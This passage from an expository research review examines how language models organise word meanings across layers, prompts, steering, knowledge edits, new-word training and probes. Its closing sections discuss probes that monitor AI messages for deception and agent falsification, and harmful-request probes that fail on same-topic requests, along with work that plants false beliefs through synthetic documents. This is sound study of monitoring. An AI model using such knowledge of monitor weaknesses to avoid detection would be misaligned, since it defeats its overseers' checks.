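Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation may be useful for function but is "not driven by it". This is convincing for word2vec, which learns only from co-occurrence, but the evidence doesn't establish it for Gemma. Their results show that co-occurrence could have produced the geometry of Gemma's unembeddings. However, Gemma was trained to predict text, and training may have strengthened some directions because they helped with prediction. The two explanations are compatible, and a match between predicted and observed eigenvectors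 doesn't show how much each contributed.

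## Does the organisation change with context and layer?

A co-occurrence table has only one row for "crane", which the bird and the machine have to share. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) describes the consequence with a model by Arora and collaborators. A word's fixed vector is roughly an average of one vector for each of its senses, weighted by how common the senses are:

v(crane) ≈ p₁v₁ + p₂v₂.

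Suppose that v₁ (the bird) and v₂ (the machine) have length 1 and are at right angles, and that 70 per cent of the uses of "crane" in the training text refer to the machine. The vector for "crane" then has a cosine of 0.92 with the machine sense and 0.39 with the bird sense. A map of fixed vectors would put "crane" among the machines, slightly towards the birds, although the word belongs fully to both fields.

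Activations can avoid this because they depend on the surrounding text. But a model then has no single map of its vocabulary, because the arrangement of words can differ between layers and between prompts.

### One vocabulary, several spaces

Vectors do different jobs at different points in a model, so there is no reason to expect the same neighbours everywhere:

| Vectors | Job | Two words should be close if |
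|---|---|---|
| embeddings | start the processing of a token | later layers can treat them alike |
| middle-layer activations | carry information about a token in its context | they play similar parts in their texts |
| final activations | predict the next token | similar words are likely to follow them |
| unembeddings | score a token as a candidate | they fit the same gaps |

Take "Hong". Its final activation has to match the unembedding of "Kong", so at the last layer it may resemble "King" in a text about giant apes. As a candidate for the next token, "Hong" competes with the beginnings of other place names. (Some models reuse their embeddings as unembeddings, in which case those two maps coincide.)

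So a result about one space may not hold in another. For example, Nava and Wyart's tree geometry was much weaker in middle-layer activations than in unembeddings.

### Separating the senses of a word

Every use of "bank" starts from the same embedding, as *ICA Lens* (2026) illustrates with four uses in GPT-2 Small, so the layers have to separate the word's senses. Early work, including a 2019 study by Ethayarajh, found that a word's vectors become more specific to their context in the upper layers. But when Ma and colleagues compared BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 in 2025, the best layer for distinguishing senses depended on the model family. In the Llama and Qwen models, the separation between senses grew and then shrank across the layers.

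Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, found the same rise and fall. They wrote pairs of sentences that use a word in two senses, such as "mouse" for the animal and for the computer device, and measured the distance between the word's two activations as 1 minus their cosine. These are the averages for unrelated senses, such as those of "bank" (means for GPT-2, medians for the others):

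| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Scott and colleagues also applied the unembeddings to each layer's activation, as if it came from the last layer, to see what the model would predict from it. The predictions for the two senses differed more with depth, and most in the late layers, where the activations had moved closer together again.

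Two activations can have high cosine similarity and still lead to very different predictions. In an invented example, the final activation for "bank" is (10, 2) in a text about money and (10, −2) in a text about a river, which gives a cosine of 0.92. If the unembedding of "loan" is (0, 2) and that of "mud" is (0, −2), the first activation makes "loan" about 3,000 times as probable as "mud", and the second makes "mud" more probable by the same factor. The shared first coordinate raises the cosine but doesn't affect the relative probability of the two words. Measuring only cosines at the last layer would therefore underestimate how well the model distinguishes the senses.

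To find out when the model settles on a sense, Scott and colleagues took the activation from one sentence, used it to replace the other sentence's activation at the same layer, and let the model continue. They measured what share of the ten most probable next tokens matched those of the first sentence. This was 23 to 34 per cent for swaps in the early layers, 66 to 79 per cent in the middle layers and 95 to 97 per cent in the late layers. The early swaps may have had no effect, since the two sentences could already share up to 40 per cent of these tokens. The late result is almost guaranteed, because the model computes its prediction from the replaced activation.

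The middle layers are therefore the informative ones, and most of the difference is present there. "Middle" is a broad term that covers layers 4 to 8 of GPT-2's 12, 7 to 16 of Llama's 28, and 15 to 48 of Qwen's 64.

Some of this difference may not come from meaning. In one of the published sentences, "The bank of the river was muddy", the clue comes after the ambiguous word. These models compute each activation only from the current token and earlier ones, so the activation at "bank" can't reflect "river" and can differ from that of another "bank" only because of the preceding words. As a control, Scott and colleagues compared the same word in reordered sentences, such as "cat" before and after "chased". In Llama's middle layers the median distance was 0.22, well below the 0.55 for ambiguous words, so position alone doesn't explain the result. A better test would use only sentences where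 the clue comes before the word.

*CoRe* (2026) tests something closer to fields, using a text encoder and captions of photographs. Context separated the senses of six ambiguous words, including "pitcher", "trunk" and "mouse", almost perfectly. The nearest other use of the same word had the same sense 98 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent by chance. Context grouped different words by field less reliably. The nearest use of a different word came from the same domain, such as baseball or dining, 43 to 49 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. The comparison included only 20 word senses, so some fields had few other members.

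### Familiar words on an arbitrary grid

The senses of "mouse" were already in the training data. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, asked whether a prompt could give familiar words an arrangement that no training text contains. (The first author is Core Francisco Park, not the Kiho Park who studied the geometry of hierarchies.)

One experiment used a four-by-four grid with 16 unrelated words, including "apple", "bird", "opera" and "math", placed on it at random. A random walk moved from each word to one directly above, below or beside it. The prompt listed the words in the order of the walk and did not mention the grid. Llama 3.1 8B had to continue the list, and its accuracy was the total probability it gave to valid next words.

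Park, Lee and colleagues averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. At layer 26 the plot came to look like the grid. The same happened with words on a ring and on a hexagonal lattice, and in several other Llama and Gemma models. To measure the fit they used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the graph and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. (It is also zero if all the activations are identical, but the plots and the model's accuracy rule that out.)

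The rearrangement takes a lot of text. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. In a later reproduction, accuracy reached about 90 per cent after roughly 1,000 tokens, by which point each of the 16 words had appeared about 60 times. Larger grids needed longer prompts.

Whether the old associations persisted depended on the layer and on the words. When "apple" and "orange" were placed on opposite sides of a ring, their activations were still fairly close at layer 6, as expected for two fruits, but were on opposite sides by layer 26. The old associations persisted more strongly for the days of the week. When Park, Lee and colleagues put the days on a ring in the wrong order, the two main directions in the activations still followed the calendar order, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth directions. The model's predictions nevertheless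 switched from the calendar order to the new one.

The new ring in the weekday plot seems to come at least partly from the prompt, because the energy in the third and fourth directions fell as the prompt grew. Some of the ring could also come from the calendar circle, which contains faster waves, as Karkada and colleagues showed for months. The next-slowest wave arranges the seven days in a ring that links days three apart. If the prompt used that order, the new ring could appear in those directions even if the prompt had contributed nothing.

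Park, Lee and colleagues connect their result with conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept gets its content from its role among other concepts. The theory is close to Lyons's 1968 definition of sense. But the grid has only one kind of link, which is symmetric and means only that two words can follow each other. The experiment shows that a prompt can reorganise graded similarity, but doesn't test whether a prompt can create a domain or make one word a hyponym of another.

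### Does the model use the grid?

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, offers a simpler explanation based on attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from other tokens. Some heads copy information from the previous token. Others, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and retrieve what came next. Together, they let the model predict "bird" after "apple" if "bird" followed "apple" earlier. On a random walk, this method always gives a valid next word, and the model can do this without a grid.

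Disabling the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy from about 90 to 40 per cent, but left the grid visible. Disabling the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut accuracy to 30 per cent and disrupted the grid. Disabling 32 other heads had little effect. Arditi concludes that the grid is a by-product of copying, because each word's activation picks up some of the word before it, which is always a neighbour on the grid.

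A small example shows why this works. The words "apple", "car", "milk" and "sand" are placed in that order on a ring, with vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. Adding to each vector the average of its two neighbours raises the cosine between neighbours from 0 to 0.67, but between opposite words only to 0.33. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors on the grid, and one round of mixing was enough to make the grid appear.

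The prompt acts as a tiny corpus, and words that occur next to each other in it become similar, much as they do in word2vec. Arditi's account does not explain why the grid takes so long to appear, even though the previous-token heads work from the start. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, partly explain the delay. They prove that if attention averages over a word's neighbours in the right way, the word's activation approaches a fixed vector, with an error of at most γ/√k after k tokens, so halving the bound takes four times as much text. Repeated averaging across layers then removes differences that change abruptly between neighbours and leaves the gradual ones, which are the coordinates of the grid. The proof assumes this attention pattern, which fits more than 70 per cent of the attention connections in real models.

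Even if the grid is a by-product, the model seems to partly rely on it when making predictions. Park, Lee and colleagues moved a word's activation to another word's position along the two main directions. The model's top prediction was then one of that other word's neighbours on the grid 57 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent without the change. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) reports that removing the three directions that best captured the grid lowered accuracy from 89 to 70 per cent, while removing three random directions had no effect. The geometry is also specific to each prompt. When Ransome kept the same 16 words but changed their places, the grid appeared in almost unrelated directions.

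The same words can have two arrangements at once. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, alternated walks on a grid with walks on a ring of the same 16 words. When the prompt contained equal amounts of each, Llama's activations showed both shapes, at right angles to each other. This resembles a word that belongs to two fields, but the evidence comes mainly from plots. In a related test with the ring, the normalised energy rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the prompt grew, although a better fit should have lowered it.

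Models also struggle to use the new arrangement for other tasks. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues reproduced the geometry in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B (*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, 2026). They then gave the models examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid, and asked them to apply it to another word. Accuracy was only about 40 per cent even on the small grid, where the models did best. Some models exceeded 75 per cent when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle.

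In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) improved nine models' performance on this task by first showing them complete solutions with the words in different places. A probe could recover the grid equally well with and without these demonstrations, but from different directions. Removing the grid's directions hurt performance more when the demonstrations were present. The representations that Lepori and colleagues call "inert" may therefore be inert because of the prompt more than because of a fixed limit of the models.

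Ordinary conversation can also change how a model organises information in its activations. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information can move from the factual to the non-factual side of a direction between the start and end of a conversation. Information unrelated to the conversation mostly stays where it was.

### How a prompt moves a thousand words

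Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied gentler changes, in 23 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and into five others that asked about the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. The effect of a prompt τ on a word w is the displacement

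φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀),

where r is the word's activation and τ₀ is the neutral prompt. If every word had the same displacement, the map would shift as a whole and all the differences between words would stay the same.

A prompt about feelings moves all the words in a broadly similar direction, but it also changes their positions relative to one another. The spread that Hu and colleagues report corresponds to a typical angle of about 38 to 50 degrees between a word's displacement and the average direction, whereas random directions would give about 90. They also found that each word moves in its own way, with the main direction of variation explaining only 7 to 15 per cent of the differences between displacements.

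In this rearrangement, concrete words stayed closer to the average direction than abstract ones (rank correlations of −0.21 to −0.41), and words with many close neighbours in word2vec moved less (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32). These correlations are modest, and word frequency, which also affects word2vec cosines, might explain some of them. The second pattern is therefore only weak evidence for Trier and Weisgerber's view that a field holds its members in place.

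Context moves words in similar ways in different models. To predict how a word would move in one model, Hu and colleagues averaged the displacements of other words in that model, giving most weight to words that had moved like it in a second model. The predictions were clearly better than those made with shuffled weights. They conclude that concepts are stable in their relations to one another and flexible in how context moves them. However, they measured stability as agreement between models given the same prompt. This doesn't show whether "owl" keeps its neighbours within one model when the prompt changes from categories to feelings, which matters more for lexical fields.

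### Defaults and sense relations

Linguists have long known that some relations between words depend on context. The opposite of "red" is "white" for wine but "green" for traffic signals. On this view, no probe could recover the opposite of "red" from a vector for the word in isolation. A field or network found in isolated words is better understood as a default that context can override.

The organisation learned in training is fairly hard to override. A few words of context can select the bird sense of "crane" because the model has already learned that sense. Imposing a new arrangement took about 1,000 tokens of repetitive text, and even then calendar order dominated the vectors for the days of the week.

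When linguists say that sense relations depend on context, they mean only the first kind of change. Wine drinkers already share the contrast between red and white, and a conversation about wine makes it relevant. A random walk from "apple" to "opera" doesn't change what those words mean in English. Trier's fields likewise belonged to a language at a particular time. Their closest counterpart in a model is what the weights store, which stays the same while the model processes a prompt.

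It is still reasonable to look for these stored patterns in isolated words, but doing so can miss relations that appear only in use. This is consistent with the high scores of Diera and Scherp's probe, which had both words in one sentence. A better test of whether a model represents "red" and "white" as opposites would take both words from text about wine, then check whether the relation weakens when the text is about traffic lights.

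## Does changing one concept change its neighbours?

Trier's main evidence for fields was that when "list" dropped out of the German key words for knowledge, its neighbours changed too. A researcher can create such a change in a language model by altering one item and measuring what else moves. Suppose the item is the model's information about owls:

| If the model has | Changing "owl" should also change |
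|---|---|
| fields | words across the whole domain, such as "robin" and "hawk", but few outside it |
| typed relations | whatever the links imply, such as whether owls lay eggs |
| graded similarity | everything, in proportion to its cosine with "owl" |

Members of a domain usually have high cosines with one another, so the first and third predictions overlap. Evidence for fields therefore again requires an extra drop at the border, beyond what the cosines explain.

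### Steering along one scale

Kozlowski and Boutyline tested the prediction about cosine. They started with a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words, such as "army" and "city", on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. On average, 24 people rated each word on each scale. The survey repeats one from 1958 that built on the work of the psychologist Charles Osgood, who found that such ratings mostly reduce to three dimensions: how good, how strong and how active something seems.

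For 32 of the scales, the researchers built an axis from ten pairs of antonyms, at layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. On every scale, a word's position along the axis correlated with its human ratings, with correlations ranging from just above 0.3 to above 0.8. Pairs of axes with a high cosine similarity also tended to represent scales on which people gave similar ratings. The first three components explained over 45 per cent of the variance among the axes in the small model and over 33 per cent in the large one. If the axes were unrelated, three components would explain only about 9 per cent. Together these components resembled the three from the survey, but only the first, good versus bad, closely matched its counterpart.

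Then they steered each word along one axis and asked the model about another. For example, they pushed "piano" towards "beautiful" and asked whether it was more soft or hard. They applied the push, a vector 0.33 times as long as the activation, only to the word itself, so it couldn't act directly on the answer. The spillover, or change in the probability of "soft", closely followed the cosine between the two axes. Two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

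Spillover was much weaker in the 70B model, but the effect on the axis that the researchers meant to change was also weaker, by a factor of about ten. They conclude that the larger model is harder to steer in general and that its features are not necessarily more independent. Dividing each spillover by the intended effect would test this explanation.

Part of the result is arithmetic. Pushing an activation w along an axis f moves it along another axis g by

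α‖w‖cos(f, g),

so with a cosine of 0.5, the second axis gets half the push. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the later layers will respond to a word's position on g when they produce an answer. The experiment shows that they do, which makes the cosines more than a description of the geometry.

But the experiment can't show whether the model has fields, because its axes are adjectival scales. Each axis is one opposite minus the other, which removes whatever the two share, including their domain component. With the invented vectors from earlier, "hot" minus "cold" and "loud" minus "quiet" are both (0, 2, 0), so steering towards "hot" would move a word just as far towards "loud", even though temperature and sound are separate fields. The experiment also can't show that "soft" and "hard" limit each other, because the researchers rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1, which forced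 one to fall when the other rose.

Engineers treat spillover as undesirable. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) measures it as f · (x − h), the shift along another feature's direction f when steering changes the activation from h to x. The method looks for an x that keeps these shifts small. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) predicts spillover from the Gram matrix of the steering vectors. Both methods measure relatedness by the angles between directions and don't distinguish a hyponym from an antonym.

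### Does damage fade with distance?

Changes to a model's weights can also spread to related concepts. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning, which trains a model to lose dangerous knowledge, in this case about biological weapons. They took 584 topics, found Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from each, and generated about 353,000 questions. The damage from all eight unlearning methods decreased with distance from the target.

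The curve is consistent with graded similarity, but because it averages over hundreds of topics, it would also fall smoothly if each topic had a sharp border at a different distance. The distances came from a separate embedding model and partly reflect wording. The nearest articles to "Agent Orange" include "Blood orange" and "Orange (colour)". Even on the closest neighbours, performance fell much less than on the exact questions the methods targeted. Rinberg and colleagues infer that unlearning suppresses particular phrasings more than it changes the underlying concepts.

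The link with cosine is stronger when the cosine comes from the edited model itself. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, studied knowledge editing, which changes a single fact by altering a model's weights. They measured the cosine between the activations for two facts, then edited one fact and measured how far the model's predictions for the other shifted. Across three models and five editing methods, the two measures had a rank correlation between 0.70 and 0.92, even though many pairs came from unrelated domains. They chose the pairs to cover a wide range of shifts, which probably raised the correlation.

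These correlations show how much a neighbouring fact changes, but not whether it changes to the right answer. A typed network makes the more specific prediction that some facts should change in a particular way and others should stay the same, however close they are.

### Do related facts follow?

In an example from *ChainEdit* (2025), an edit changes Alice's father to Carol. Under the rule that a person's mother is the father's spouse, Alice's mother should now be Carol's spouse, Mary. After standard editing methods, the model still gives Alice's mother as Rose, the answer from before the edit.

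A benchmark called RippleEdits tests several kinds of consequence. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates them with the musician Prince, whose sibling the editor replaces with someone else. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 edits with AlphaEdit, a leading editing method:

| Type of question | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| another name for the subject | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | 100% |
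| a further fact about the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 48% |
| a description of the subject | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 0% |
| a logical consequence | Who is Alice's mother, given her new father? | 21% |
| an unrelated fact, which should stay the same | Who is Prince's mother? | 60% |

The edit works for the subject's names but never for a description such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records", which also refers to Prince. It seems to attach to the name rather than the person. In a network where all these facts shared one node for Prince, the edit would also work for descriptions of him.

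More recent results confirm that edits spread unreliably. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5 per cent of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7 per cent of those that should have stayed the same became incorrect. With Llama 3 8B, their own method scored 72.1 per cent on logical consequences, compared with 63.1 per cent for the best earlier method. But every method in that comparison also received the related facts and edited them directly, so the scores measure how well a method can install a group of facts. The 21 per cent in the table is a better guide to how far one change spreads by itself.

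Huang and colleagues also compared the results with how close the facts were inside GPT-J. Unwanted changes were more common between closer facts, which fits graded similarity. Correct changes were most common at moderate closeness and became rarer when facts were very close but needed different new answers. An edit apparently tends to push nearby facts in the same direction, even when they should change differently or not at all.

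The fault may lie with the editing methods, so this doesn't prove that models lack typed relations. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared AlphaEdit with fine-tuning (further training) on 40,000 artificial documents that treat a false claim as true. One claim was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.3 70B generally applied such claims in tasks that didn't mention them. For the cake claim, these tasks included programming a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. AlphaEdit rarely had this effect. Fine-tuning was less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity.

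The comparison is slightly unfair to AlphaEdit. The documents were based on detailed descriptions of a world where the claim is true, and these included some of its implications, so the model may have been trained directly on some consequences instead of inferring them. Still, training on a claim in many contexts can also change how the model handles related facts.

### If a cobra were a dog

Hyponymy makes a stricter test possible, because a hyponym should inherit the properties of its general term. Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024), in *TAXI*, moved subjects to new categories and asked multiple-choice questions about their properties. If a cobra becomes a kind of dog, for example, it should bark. They used Llama 2 7B and compared fine-tuning, an editing method called ROME, and a prompt that told the model to imagine the change:

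| | Before editing | Fine-tuning | ROME | Prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the new category | 3% | 98% | 78% | 100% | |
| Right about properties that should change | 14% | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| Right about properties that should stay | 78% | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

After fine-tuning, the model nearly always assigned the subject to its new category, but it did no better than guessing on the properties that should have changed. With ROME, it did better than guessing, but about half as well as people. The fairest comparison with people is the model prompted to imagine the change, because they were also told to imagine it, and the gap between them was almost as large. Llama 2 is an old, small model, so a current one might do much better.

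Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, come closest to separating typed relations from similarity. They told four models that, for example, birds are "daxable", a made-up property, and asked whether robins are daxable too. The models usually answered according to category, and 79 to 90 per cent of their answers were correct. They were also more likely to answer yes when the two things were similar. Category and similarity can conflict, since on a measure based on human judgements a bee is more similar to a bird (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82).

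The researchers then trained a method to find a set of directions in the activations that carries the information "B is a kind of A". They copied the values along those directions from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. For example, copying from a prompt about birds and orchids into one about birds and robins should turn a yes into a no. This worked in 80 to 85 per cent of cases on a balanced set. On a harder set, in which the members were dissimilar to their category and the non-members were similar to it, it worked in 63 to 67 per cent. Guessing would give about 50 per cent.

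The same directions therefore seem to carry both hyponymy and similarity. A pure typed network would treat penguins like robins, while pure similarity would favour bees over penguins. Success fell by only three to five points with a second measure of similarity, based on how words occur in text, so how much hyponymy and similarity are mixed depends on which kind of similarity we mean.

### Competition between output words

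None of these experiments tests whether words limit one another. An experiment in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) seems to come closer. Sun and colleagues trained models on single odd texts, one of which associated joy with the colour vermilion. A model trained on this text also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The effect was much weaker for questions about countries or jobs.

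The spread of "vermilion" through questions about colour looks like the effect of a lexical field, but it may not have reached questions about countries because those don't invite a colour word as an answer. The experiment also tracks one word across many contexts, not what happened to the other colour words, which Trier would have asked about.

Some of the neighbours' loss of probability is unavoidable, because the softmax function turns a model's scores for candidate tokens into probabilities that add up to 1. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains that raising one score increases the total the softmax divides by, so every other token loses probability. Suppose a model gives "brown" 0.6, "grey" 0.3 and "vermilion" 0.1. If only the score of "vermilion" rises, until its probability is 0.4, then "brown" falls to 0.4 and "grey" to 0.2.

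Raising one word's score in the softmax, with the other scores fixed, lowers the probability of every other word by the same proportion, whatever its domain. If "brown" and "grey" each lose a third of their probability, so does "carburettor", and the ratios between these words stay the same. This resembles Trier's school grades, where a new mark takes cases from the others, but in a field the nearest neighbours should lose most. The softmax probabilities are also only for the next word, so they can change without any change in how the model represents "brown".

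Training can change both the competition and the representations. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out a formula by Ren and Sutherland that separates them. If a model takes one small training step on the text x with the answer y, its log-probabilities for another text x′ change by approximately

−η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y).

G is the gradient of the error on x with respect to the scores, and η is the step size. K measures how far a change to the weights that affects x also affects x′. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities through the softmax, so raising one word's score lowers the probabilities of the others. Evidence for a field would have to come from K, which should be large between texts about owls and texts about robins, and should drop at the border of the domain by more than similarity explains.

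### Adding a word

According to Trier, a change to one word restructures its whole field, so a new word should reduce its neighbours' share of the field. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to the language model Gemma 3 4B. They gave each word an embedding and put the word into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", followed by answers of the desired kind, such as single sentences or flattery. They trained only the new embeddings.

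Hewitt and colleagues measured how far each new word moved the model from its normal behaviour towards that of the training examples. The average over seven concepts was 92 per cent, but the figure for long answers was only 36 per cent. The model could often describe what a new word meant, even though its training included no definitions. When asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, it suggested "lack". Requesting "a lack answer" shortened Gemma's responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the synonym seems wrong. It also shortened the responses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model.

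*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), which proposed adding new words to a frozen model, points out that freezing guarantees identical output whenever the new word is absent. In the experiments by Hewitt and colleagues, the model also can't produce the new word, so it takes no probability from other words in the softmax. "Short" and "brief" keep their embeddings and have the same probability of appearing in any text without the new word.

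This shows that a word can acquire a usable meaning from existing words without changing them. That supports Cann's objection about tulips, since a model could learn "erythronium" this way and treat "tulip" as before. On Lyons's 1968 definition, by contrast, "short" has a new sense because it has gained a near-synonym, although nothing the model stores for "short" has changed. The result isn't evidence against Trier's account of natural languages, because freezing the model rules out the effect he described.

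A variant in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) includes the new word among the possible outputs, so the new word can take probability from the others even if it means nothing. According to *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, a new word that starts with small random numbers can take almost all the probability in every context. This happens because its score is close to 0, while in some models all the old words have large negative scores. If 50,000 old words each score −20, a new word with a score of 0 gets 99.99 per cent of the probability. The old words then almost disappear from the output, although their vectors haven't changed.

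*Note on adding new elements to the vocabulary* recommends starting the new word's vector at the average of the existing vectors instead. The new word's score is then the average of the old scores, so with n old words its probability can't exceed 1/(n + 1). With 50,000 old words, each loses at most 1/50,001 of its probability, again regardless of domain.

A test of Trier's claim must let the old words change. *Token Distillation* (2025) notes that engineers who add tokens don't usually freeze the old embeddings during further training. A researcher could therefore train a model on text without the word "sparrow", add the word, and continue training on text that includes it. An identical copy would get the same further training without the sentences about sparrows. If "finch" came to cover fewer birds in the first model than in the second, while "trout" and "hammer" hardly differed between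 them, that would be evidence that a new word reshapes its field. The researcher would need to check the activations as well as the output, because competition from "sparrow" alone could make "finch" a less probable output.

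## What should a probe or a dictionary feature be taken to show?

Most researchers cannot train two copies of a model to test whether one word limits the meaning of another, so they train a probe or look for a dictionary feature with a promising label. The conclusions they can draw depend on the examples the probe was trained to separate, or on the objective used to train the dictionary.

### How negatives shape a probe

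A probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones. The invented vectors for temperature and sound show how much the negatives matter. They were hot = (3, 1, 0), cold = (3, −1, 0), loud = (0, 1, 3) and quiet = (0, −1, 3). The simplest way to build a probe for "hot" is to subtract the average of the negatives from "hot" and use the result as the direction. With "loud" and "quiet" as negatives, this gives (3, 1, −3). With "cold" as the only negative, it gives (0, 2, 0). For all three negatives together, the table uses the direction that leaves the widest gap between "hot" and the other words:

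| Negatives | Direction | hot | cold | loud | quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| loud, quiet | (3, 1, −3) | 10 | 8 | −8 | −10 |
| cold | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| cold, loud, quiet | (1, 3, −1) | 6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |

A probe for "hot" trained only against unrelated words detects temperature in general, so "cold" scores almost as high as "hot". If "cold" is the only negative, the shared temperature component cancels out, as it did in Kozlowski and Boutyline's axes, and the probe responds just as strongly to "loud". Only the probe trained with both kinds of negatives singles out "hot". The researcher with the bird probe should therefore keep hammers and buses as negatives and add trout and dogs.

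### Fifty deceptive messages

Negative training examples from the same lexical field matter most when the target is rare. In an invented example, a company monitors 10,000 messages from an AI model, of which 50 are deceptive, 950 discuss deception honestly (such as advice on spotting fraud) and 9,000 are unrelated to deception. A broad probe was trained with only unrelated messages as negatives, while a narrow probe's negatives also included honest messages about deception.

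| Messages | Number | Broad probe fires on | Narrow probe fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| deceptive | 50 | 90%, or 45 | 80%, or 40 |
| honest, about deception | 950 | 60%, or 570 | 5%, or 47.5 |
| unrelated | 9,000 | 1%, or 90 | 1%, or 90 |
| all alarms | | 705 | 177.5 |

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 45/705 (about 6 per cent) for the broad probe and 40/177.5 (about 23 per cent) for the narrow one. The narrow probe misses five more deceptive messages but raises about 520 fewer false alarms.

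A test set without the 950 honest messages would wrongly rank the broad probe above the narrow one, because the broad probe would catch 90 per cent of deceptive messages and the narrow probe 80 per cent, both with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Better negatives from the field also have a limited effect. Unrelated messages are so numerous that they cause most of the narrow probe's remaining false alarms.

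Researchers often report AUROC, also called AUC, which is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. A probe can have a high AUROC but low precision when positive examples are rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. But at a threshold that flags 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught only 56.8 per cent of the transcripts with falsification, and at a threshold that flags 1 per cent, it caught 18.9 per cent. If these rates applied to the 10,000 messages, precision would be about 12 per cent at the looser threshold and 9 per cent at the stricter one.

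### False alarms on the same topic

Real probes can do worse than the broad probe in the example. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) built probes for harmful requests in five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using harmful requests from AdvBench as positives and ordinary instructions from Alpaca as negatives. Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95 per cent of harmful requests. On a broad test with harmless requests from a third collection, AUROC was at least 0.996 for every model, and the probes flagged at most 1.2 per cent of the harmless requests.

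Schwarz then applied the same probes and thresholds to 70 pairs of requests. Each pair shares a topic and has similar wording, but one request asks for something harmful and the other for legitimate work. AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. The probes still caught 94 to 100 per cent of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69 to 99 per cent of the harmless ones (69 out of 70 for the Llama probe).

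The probes had learned something about harm, because the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83 to 93 per cent of pairs. But the topic raised both scores so much that no single threshold worked well for all the pairs. In the notation of domain components, a probe with direction w gives a word or text the score w · d + w · u. The topic's part, w · d, was often larger than the difference in w · u between a harmful request and a harmless one.

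Training on matched pairs largely solved the problem. In the three models that Schwarz tested this way, AUROC on held-out pairs rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. The distinction was therefore present in the activations, and the probe had not needed it to separate the original negatives from the positives. But a classifier given only the words of the requests reached about 0.95 with the same training, and adding the activation probe's predictions did not clearly improve it. The matched probe may therefore be detecting differences in wording that a much simpler method could find. Neither method can detect what the text leaves out, such as whether someone who asks about a piece of malware has permission to analyse it.

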